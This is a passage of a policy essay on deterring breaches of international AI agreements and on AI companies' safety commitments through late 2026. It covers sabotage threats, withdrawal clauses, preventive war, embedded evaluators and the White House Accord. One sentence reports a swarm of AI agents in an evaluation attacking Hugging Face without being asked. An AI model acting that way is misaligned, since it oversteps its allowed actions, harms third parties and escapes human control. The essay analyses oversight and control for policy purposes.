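| Loss of market or chip access | Usually, though exporters would object | Not against chips the rival already owns, unless they need licences |
| Suspending one's own limits | Yes, if the accuser wants to train anyway | It can't stop the run but can shorten the cheat's lead |
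| Withdrawal | Less, for small breaches | Not if the treaty requires long notice |
| Sabotage | Yes, if the accuser has shown that it can do it | Perhaps, by delaying the run |
| Force | Only if the accuser fears a decisive defeat | Yes, at known sites, but at the risk of war |

Trade penalties can work quickly against governments. In October 2025 China announced wide new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many foreign manufacturers need, and Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff. Both backed down within about three weeks. But a ban on selling chips would not stop a training run that already has its chips unless they needed regular licences to keep working, and a state planning to cheat would try to avoid buying chips like that.

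A threat to suspend one's own limits is easier to believe because the injured side may want to train a larger model anyway. If it confirmed the breach after seven weeks and immediately began an equal 13-week training run, it would finish in week 20, seven weeks after the cheat. That delay may be acceptable if leads matter little, but too long if AI can quickly improve itself. Starting immediately requires spare chips and trained staff, so a government that relies on this threat has to keep them ready while it obeys the agreement. Its rival may then suspect that it is preparing to cheat.

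A suspension can also be partial. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in February 2023, it stopped inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limit on warheads. The United States withheld similar data and cancelled Russian inspectors' visas, but also stayed within the limit. The US response did not bring inspections back before the treaty expired in February 2026, but it denied Russia a one-sided advantage.

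Force is the hardest threat to believe. Suppose a confrontation stops the secret run but is worth −20 points to the injured side, a decisive defeat is worth −100, and an open race is worth 10. If doing nothing leads to defeat with probability u and otherwise to an open race, it is worth 10 − 110u, so the injured side would rather fight only if u is above about 27%. A rival has little reason to fear an attack if it keeps each breach small enough that u stays below that figure.

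### Withdrawal clauses

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause twice. In 1992 international inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked in February 1993 to examine two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and gave notice. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it had to wait only that remaining day, and it left. It tested a bomb in October 2006.

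The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period gave diplomats three months to bargain with North Korea in 1993 and almost no time in 2003. It also did not undo what North Korea had gained as a member. This is why the MIRI draft would require 12 months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters before a member can leave.

A long notice period for withdrawal protects the other parties when a member changes its mind, but it would protect a violator if the injured party had to wait just as long to respond to a breach. An agreement therefore needs separate rules for each case. It could make a party that withdraws without alleging a breach wait a year, with inspectors still on its sites, but let a party that finds a serious breach immediately suspend the corresponding limit on itself. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets one side of a two-party treaty suspend or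 end it after a material breach by the other.

A government that wants to race could falsely accuse a rival of a breach to avoid giving the year's notice. Negotiators could make this harder by having a suspension lapse after, say, 60 days unless the accuser has presented its evidence and accepted an inspection of its own sites.

### Sabotage as a general deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely on the threat of sabotage even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it didn't. Other states would have reason to wreck the project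 either way, and a state that expected this would be less likely to start.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial because the threat is to make a rival's AI project fail, whereas the nuclear threat is to retaliate after an attack.

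Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to spy first and then turn to covert sabotage, such as having insiders or hackers spoil a training run. It could next launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling systems, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

The threat of sabotage can work only if the rival can see the project in time and stop it, the builder knows roughly which work will provoke an attack, and both sides can keep sabotage from growing into a general war. To make a wider war easier to avoid, Hendrycks and colleagues propose discussing the escalation ladder in advance and putting large data centres far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and hostile minor states, which would be harder to deter.

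"Superintelligence Strategy" seeks above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research and build their own successors without human researchers. It dismisses a moratorium that has no threat behind it, arguing that armed forces want many of the abilities a moratorium would ban, and that each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on. The plan still includes inspections, because a government that can see its rival's projects is less likely to attack one by mistake.

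### The objections to it

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argued that a state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses the project, which is about what it would lose to sabotage. The shared payoffs support their argument. If a state is left with an open race worth 10 whether it gives up its bid or tries and fails, it loses nothing by trying, so it should try even if sabotage has a 99% chance of succeeding.

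Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a bid has other drawbacks. The builder would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. If a failed bid set the builder back an extra 10 points, a chance of sabotage above 90% would deter it. They add that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined state, because it slows the project and steers it away from the most dangerous methods.

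That reply is reasonable, but deterrence works better with an agreement, because the builder then has something to lose. If giving up the bid brings mutual restraint, worth 30, the required chance falls from 90% to 70% with the same extra loss.

Another dispute is about how well states can monitor a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that monitoring is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. By contrast, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China will be able to track American projects because American companies probably can't keep out its spies. The United States might find it harder to see into Chinese laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without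 MAIM. They are right, but a government that has promised to attack at a certain point has more reason to act on poor evidence.

Critics also doubt that anyone could draw the red line in time. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the MIRI draft, warned that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years, and say that if those projections are wrong, the same monitoring could support an earlier red line. They also argue that a vague threat can still work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though it is unclear exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

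An attack on a power grid is a recognisable event, but companies hand research over to AI systems gradually. A developer could therefore cross a vague red line without taking any single clear step, and its rival might notice only afterwards. A red line that inspectors can measure, such as a cap on training compute, would probably deter better, even if it matched the danger less closely.

Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. *Against racing to AGI* similarly predicts that deterrence would slow AI progress rather than halt it. If companies then protected their projects well against hackers, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation the paper describes as dangerously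 unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their data centres in ways a rival would see as a serious escalation.

Some strategists recommend protecting data centres against attack. Karl Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues lists three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive. Hiding, hardening and duplicating data centres would all make an attack more likely to fail. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces. That would make an attack less tempting, but it would also weaken China's best response to an American breach. If China did the same, America's response to a Chinese breach would be weaker too. A possible compromise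 is to protect the data centres that ordinary services depend on and leave the largest training sites exposed.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim of sabotage might not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it. This seems right before an attack but less so afterwards, because a government that doesn't know who ruined its training run can't tell whether it was punished for a breach. It may even blame its rival for a software fault.

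Rehman and colleagues also called the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They compare sabotage to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike China, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the bombing of 2025 did not prevent another war in 2026.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

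If superintelligence would not bring a decisive strategic advantage, states have much less reason to sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain such an advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a short lead into a long one.

Even a long lead would not be decisive if the other side could still destroy the leader's cities. Fearon thinks a well-prepared state could always do so. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined the same question in *Foreign Affairs*. They told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, it would give a state unrivalled power to coerce others. AI might undermine deterrence by finding hidden submarines and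 mobile launchers, disabling the systems that send launch orders, or running a missile defence that almost nothing could get through. Patell and Guest cite the *Foreign Affairs* article among the works that show how many demanding technical conditions this would require.

Suppose the defender has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker's missile defences stop 90% of them, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 90%. The attacker would still be taking a one in ten risk of losing at least one city. To reduce that risk to 1% with the same defences, it would need a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher.

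Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees. He thinks a large lead in AI could make possible a successful first strike against an enemy's nuclear forces. Military planners have long considered such a strike, which could start and end a war within hours. The calculation above doesn't rule out a successful strike, because the failures may not be independent. A single flaw in the launch system could disable all 100 launchers together.

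But the attacker could not test that flaw without revealing it, so Fearon's side seems to have the better argument about large, varied arsenals. Pimpale's argument is stronger for small ones. China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and North Korea perhaps 50, so a lead that was useless against China might still be decisive against North Korea.

### How likely is a preventive war?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, leave open whether a decisive advantage is possible and examine what follows for people who believe it is. If the United States should race to build superintelligence because its first owner would gain military dominance, China and Russia have the same reason to fear an American project. They might attack it with conventional weapons, cyberattacks or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They would have to attack before the system was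 finished.

On this reasoning, a state can race safely only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, if they can't detect the project, or if they believe they can win. Katzke and Futerman consider the first condition inconsistent with the case for racing, and the second unlikely because the data centres are so large. In the third case, the race is close and the United States may lose it. They conclude that both sides are in a "trust dilemma", which is essentially the assurance game, and that each would stop if it could verify that the other had.

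Their argument works against anyone who calls for a race and ignores how rivals would react. It is less convincing about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI, but companies train their most advanced models for paying customers, on the same chips such a project would use.

Estimates of the risk of preventive conflict differ widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who consider it likely, at one extreme and the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette at the other. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged war improbable in each. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, than to prevent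 a rival's monopoly. Another study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

The payoffs used above for force suggest why. With war at −20 points, a laggard whose attack is certain to work should attack a leader if it sees more than a 27% chance of a decisive defeat. If a failed attack brings both the war and the defeat, worth −120, that threshold rises to 45% when the attack has an 80% chance of success, and to 73% when it has an even chance. Chinese leaders with the beliefs described earlier, who put the risk at 18%, would not attack in any of these cases. A state that already had AGI might expect a better chance of success and smaller losses.

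The best historical test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. American officials regarded the Soviet Union as hostile and knew it wanted a bomb. Some generals and commentators favoured attacking first, but President Truman never did. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, too few to be sure of winning, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response. American intelligence also thought the first Soviet bomb was probably several years away when the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Many Americans also thought starting such a war would be wrong.

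The Truman administration did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the American nuclear monopoly, although Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack more likely. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but did not do so. These cases support the low estimates. They are weaker evidence about a rival that expects to be helpless forever, because Truman did not believe that a Soviet bomb would end American independence. Israel, which saw a threat to its survival, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

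A war could also start without anyone deciding on a preventive attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments might each expect to win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its weapons. A government that feared a first strike might also hand launch decisions to a computer. The Soviet "dead hand" system, designed to help launch the country's missiles if an attack killed its leaders, is a precedent.

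In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a slower race would help. Kreps thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage expects speed to make companies and governments neglect safety and to strengthen the urge to strike first. An agreement with inspections could make the race more open without making it faster.

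### When a threat protects an agreement and when it destroys one

A severe penalty can make up for imperfect inspections. In the earlier example, inspectors who investigated each alarm falsely accused an honest government in 1.4% of periods. Deterring a rival tempted by a prize of 100 points required an 80% chance of timely detection if a finding of guilt led only to an open race. Threatening an attack that would leave the rival with −20 points would lower the required chance to 63%, provided that the rival believed the threat.

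The same threat is disastrous if the accusers are careless. If f is the chance in each period that an honest party suffers an attack by mistake, restraint is worth V to it, where

V = 3 + 0.9[(1 − f)V − 20f].

When the rate of false accusations, f, is 1.4%, restraint is worth about 24 points. When a single alarm is enough for an accusation, f is 14% and restraint is worth only 2 points, so even a security seeker would do better in an open race, which is worth 10. The race becomes the better choice once f exceeds 7.4%.

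| Chance of a mistaken attack in each period | Value of restraint to an honest party | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Keep the agreement |
| 1.4% | 24 | Keep the agreement |
| 7.4% | 10 | Either |
| 14% | 2 | Race |

A security seeker in that position would probably also hide its data centres and hurry to finish before its rival could attack. This would make it look like a maximalist to the rival. Threats of force are therefore safest if they apply only to a few large, measurable breaches, if an investigation comes first, and if a party that complies can be sure it won't be attacked.

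Hendrycks and Khoja believe that deterrence can lead to such an agreement. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to let inspectors show that it isn't making a bid for dominance, and inspections make mistaken attacks less likely. Michael Mazarr prefers to begin with reassurance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

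The right order depends on what the rival already intends. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and IAPS notes that influential people there are more likely than those in the US to doubt that current language models will lead to it. If so, an early American threat to sabotage Chinese projects would have little to deter, and it might even persuade Chinese officials that superintelligence is worth fighting over.

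## Commitments between AI companies

AI companies have been making promises about how they will race since 2018, without waiting for their governments to agree on anything. No treaty or inspectorate stands behind these promises, so a rival has to judge each one from its terms. Five questions cover most of what it needs to know:

1. What triggers the promise, and could an outsider tell that this had happened?
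2. Who checks that the company is keeping it?
3. Who can waive or rewrite it?
4. What would the company lose by breaking it?
5. Does it depend on what rivals do?

The best answer to the last question is unclear. A promise that applies regardless of what rivals do may be too burdensome to keep, but one that depends on their actions may never take effect.

### Promises made before 2026

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

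If OpenAI kept its charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI, it would end a race just as it became most dangerous. But only OpenAI would decide whether a rival met those conditions, nobody else had a right to check, and its board could rewrite the charter. Breaking the promise would probably bring little more than embarrassment. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". State attorneys general can hold a charity to its legal purpose, but they would struggle to establish a duty to stop competing from such broad wording.

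The promise also depends on OpenAI admitting that a rival is both ahead and careful. Rivals rarely agree about that. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise.

An if-then commitment avoids this difficulty because it is triggered by tests of the company's own models. The company promises to put specific safeguards in place before going further if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Anthropic adopted the first well-known policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy required stronger protection against theft and misuse if a model could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and Anthropic would pause if that protection was not ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

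Anthropic kept its promise in May 2025 by putting the stronger protection in place for Claude Opus 4 when it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some insiders. A company that writes the policy, runs the tests and grades the results can meet its commitments partly by changing them.

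A California law in force since January 2026 makes these policies partly enforceable. A large developer that does not follow its own published policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small penalty for a company of that size. The developer can still change the policy easily, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Some policies also let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does not match them. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment, and still keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024.

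A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if one company is already selling a dangerous model without safeguards, a second company that keeps its own loses customers and may not make anyone much safer. The clause might also discourage carelessness a little, since a company that expects others to copy it has less to gain. But the clause could also lead a company to relax its safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival has dropped theirs. If each of five rivals has an independent 10% chance each year of wrongly appearing to have dropped its safeguards, there is a 41% chance each year that at least one will. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps, because a rival could then correct a false report.

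### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original promise to pause applied regardless of how far ahead it was. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The payoffs of the two games described at the start suggest why. A company gets 10 points if it delays while its rival trains, but 30 if both train. Keeping the old promise would therefore have left Anthropic 20 points worse off whenever its rivals kept training, and a rival that worked this out would already have doubted the promise. The new policy is easier to believe, but it requires a pause only when Anthropic would lose little by pausing.

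A company may almost never have the significant lead that would require it to pause. Amodei said in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If a lead of a few months isn't significant, no company will have to pause while the race is close, which is when a leader has the strongest reason to cut safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic did change its promise openly and before breaking it, so rivals could at least see what it had removed.

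### The autumn of 2026 and the embedded evaluators

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI development. Employees can't bind the firms they work for, because they don't decide when a training run starts, but if a firm breaks a promise, they can hurt it by leaving. They also have some influence over rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

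Amodei had published the first part, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in September. It gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, a swarm of AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

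He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist with ongoing, employee-like access to a company who checks that it follows its safety practices and reports incidents. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace development and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

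This is the strongest promise any of the companies has made, judged by the five questions. It has no trigger to dispute, and Anthropic's version doesn't depend on what rivals do. Anthropic can still end the arrangement, but the evaluators would notice immediately, and their departure would be hard to explain. By the end of November, Amodei could report that evaluators had begun work.

Outsiders with this sort of access can learn things a company would not announce. Anthropic invited METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. A rival would want to know this estimate when deciding whether to believe Anthropic's talk of slowing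 down.

Evaluators who see a problem may still be unable to stop it, though. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. Those supervisors had legal powers, which METR lacks. An evaluator's main sanction is publicity, which works only if its contract allows it to publish bad news.

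The promise is also only about access, so a company could admit evaluators to every meeting and still train models as fast as it liked.

### Two statements on 30 November

Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January so that it could better protect the model's files against theft and make the model behave more reliably as intended. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then.

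Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving over 100 more. The company was also trying out a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, nobody may use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Security and safety research are exempt. If a company builds a new model every six months, adding 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 8%.

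Amodei wants the law to require much more from every company at or near the frontier:

- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it
- tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block training or release
- embedded evaluators
- a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve its successor
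- safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities, with power to stop models that don't meet them

None of this binds Anthropic yet, except what it has chosen to do. No outside event triggers its delay, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts.

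That is too pessimistic about the past. According to the same article, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to expensive lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The law gives far less assurance about future plans, because a company that describes a plan honestly can usually change it later. Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap by confirming when the run starts and what Anthropic fixed beforehand.

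How much Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race this close. If METR's estimate is right, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did a year earlier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, which may mean investors saw no great sacrifice, but this evidence is weak too because index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic also held back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, but it had released new versions of two models on 9 November.

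Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with evidence that people could still monitor what the models were doing.

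The companies would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one fifth, the perplexity falls to 5. OpenAI promised to publish its figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

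Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit on perplexity could therefore become less restrictive when developers let a model reason for longer, as could a cap on training compute. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check.

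OpenAI's proposal does poorly on the five questions so far. As Diario TI points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman himself called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Their firmest statement was that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control. A rival can't plan around that statement, because OpenAI itself would judge whether it was surrendering control.

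In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, a step it said came at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reported. It complained that a company in this position makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards.

### Why a one-sided delay informs rivals without binding them

Anthropic's delay is some evidence of what it wants. In the assurance game, a company holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. If it starts out thinking the chance is 50%, it will change its mind after a rival announces a delay only if companies that will go on holding back are more than twice as likely to announce one as companies that won't. Anthropic's announcement may not meet that standard, because a company that only wanted to protect its next model from thieves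 before training it at full speed could have announced the same six-week delay.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gains 20 points by training whether or not Anthropic waits, so the news doesn't change its best choice. Google did not slow its releases that autumn. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

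A conditional pledge could do more. Anthropic might promise to delay for as long as its rival did, and to train as soon as its rival trained. If the rival believed this, it could no longer expect 70 points from training while Anthropic delayed. It would get 50 by delaying and 30 by training, so it would delay.

The rival could still train in secret. If Anthropic has a chance q of finding out in time, secret training is worth 70(1 − q) + 30q to the rival, which is less than 50 only when q is above one half. Anthropic would be just as tempted to cheat, so the rival would need evaluators inside Anthropic too. Embedded evaluators don't slow anyone down, but probably the best argument for them is that without them, a company that makes a conditional pledge can only guess what the other company is doing.

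A badly chosen condition can make such a pledge worthless. Tech Trenches says that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept". If five rivals each have an independent 80% chance of joining, there is only a 33% chance that all of them will. Requiring at least four of the five raises the chance to 74%, but one company could then keep racing while the others slow down. The others might accept that risk if the company was far behind, but they would be foolish to accept it from a leading developer such as Google.

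### What antitrust law allows

American companies can't simply agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it did any good. A prosecutor might see an agreement between two laboratories to delay their next models as this kind of agreement. A company can be fined $100 million or more, and its executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

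Concern for safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept that competition itself was the problem. Encouragement from officials does not help much either. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Court said that the companies would have had no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

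A public conditional pledge has its own legal risk, because it resembles an offer to rivals. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers. Its chief executive had told investors what prices Valassis would charge if its only major rival stopped pursuing Valassis's customers, and had said that Valassis would otherwise return to a price war. The commission treated this as an invitation to collude. It might be more lenient about a promise to delay a dangerous model, but a company's lawyers would be wary of relying on that.

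Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Each company can delay independently and hope that others follow, and companies can jointly ask Congress for a law. They can also develop common tests and security standards. Courts judge these by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can approve voluntary agreements for national defence and give participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies in 2020.

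This makes the difference between the two proposals of 30 November more important. Amodei wants a public authority to impose the limits, so the companies would not have to agree with each other about output. Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on the limits among themselves. An agreement about how to test models would probably be legal, but one that stopped every laboratory at the same level of capability might need an exemption.

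### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one document that the main American developers have all signed, avoids this problem because it does not limit output. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its main terms. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator assess its controls, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

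Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that turning the Accord's steps into law might later make sense.

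The Accord had no public timetable at first. CNA reported that the White House announced dates after a meeting with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the board committees, which the companies "will aim" to have meet by that date to review compliance.

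The dates improve the Accord considerably, because anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor by December 31. It will be much harder to judge the auditor's quality. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and results from two companies may not be comparable.

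An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' independence matters. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. The AI companies could adopt most of these changes without a new law.

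Even an excellent auditor would only check controls that each company chose for itself. No signatory promised to delay anything, so the Accord gives a rival no reason to expect restraint. The Accord could still be useful later, because auditors who already know a company's systems could check compliance with a limit on training if Congress or the companies adopted one.

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
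|---|---|
| OpenAI would stop competing and assist a safer leader (2018) | Never publicly invoked |
| Anthropic would protect dangerous models more strongly (2023) | Kept in 2025, after it had narrowed the standard |
| Anthropic would pause without adequate safeguards (2023) | Changed in February 2026 |
| Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators | Begun, by its own account |
| OpenAI would match this | Promised in September; it must also hire an auditor under the Accord |
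| Anthropic would delay pretraining until January | Under way, by its own account |
| Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new models for capability research | On trial |
| OpenAI would publish its perplexity over time | Announced, with no outside check on the figures |
| Accord: internal team, external auditor and process for controls | Due 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards and a board committee meeting | Due 31 January 2027 |

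### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics repeated the accusation after the November essay. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argued that rules that only frontier laboratories can afford to follow would let those laboratories write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei said nothing about how to control the officials who could switch off a model, Freedom Bunker reported.

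After years of judging corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. He is probably right, but their sincerity doesn't answer the charge, because a rule can have sincere supporters and still enrich somebody, including those supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who disapproved of drink, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally.

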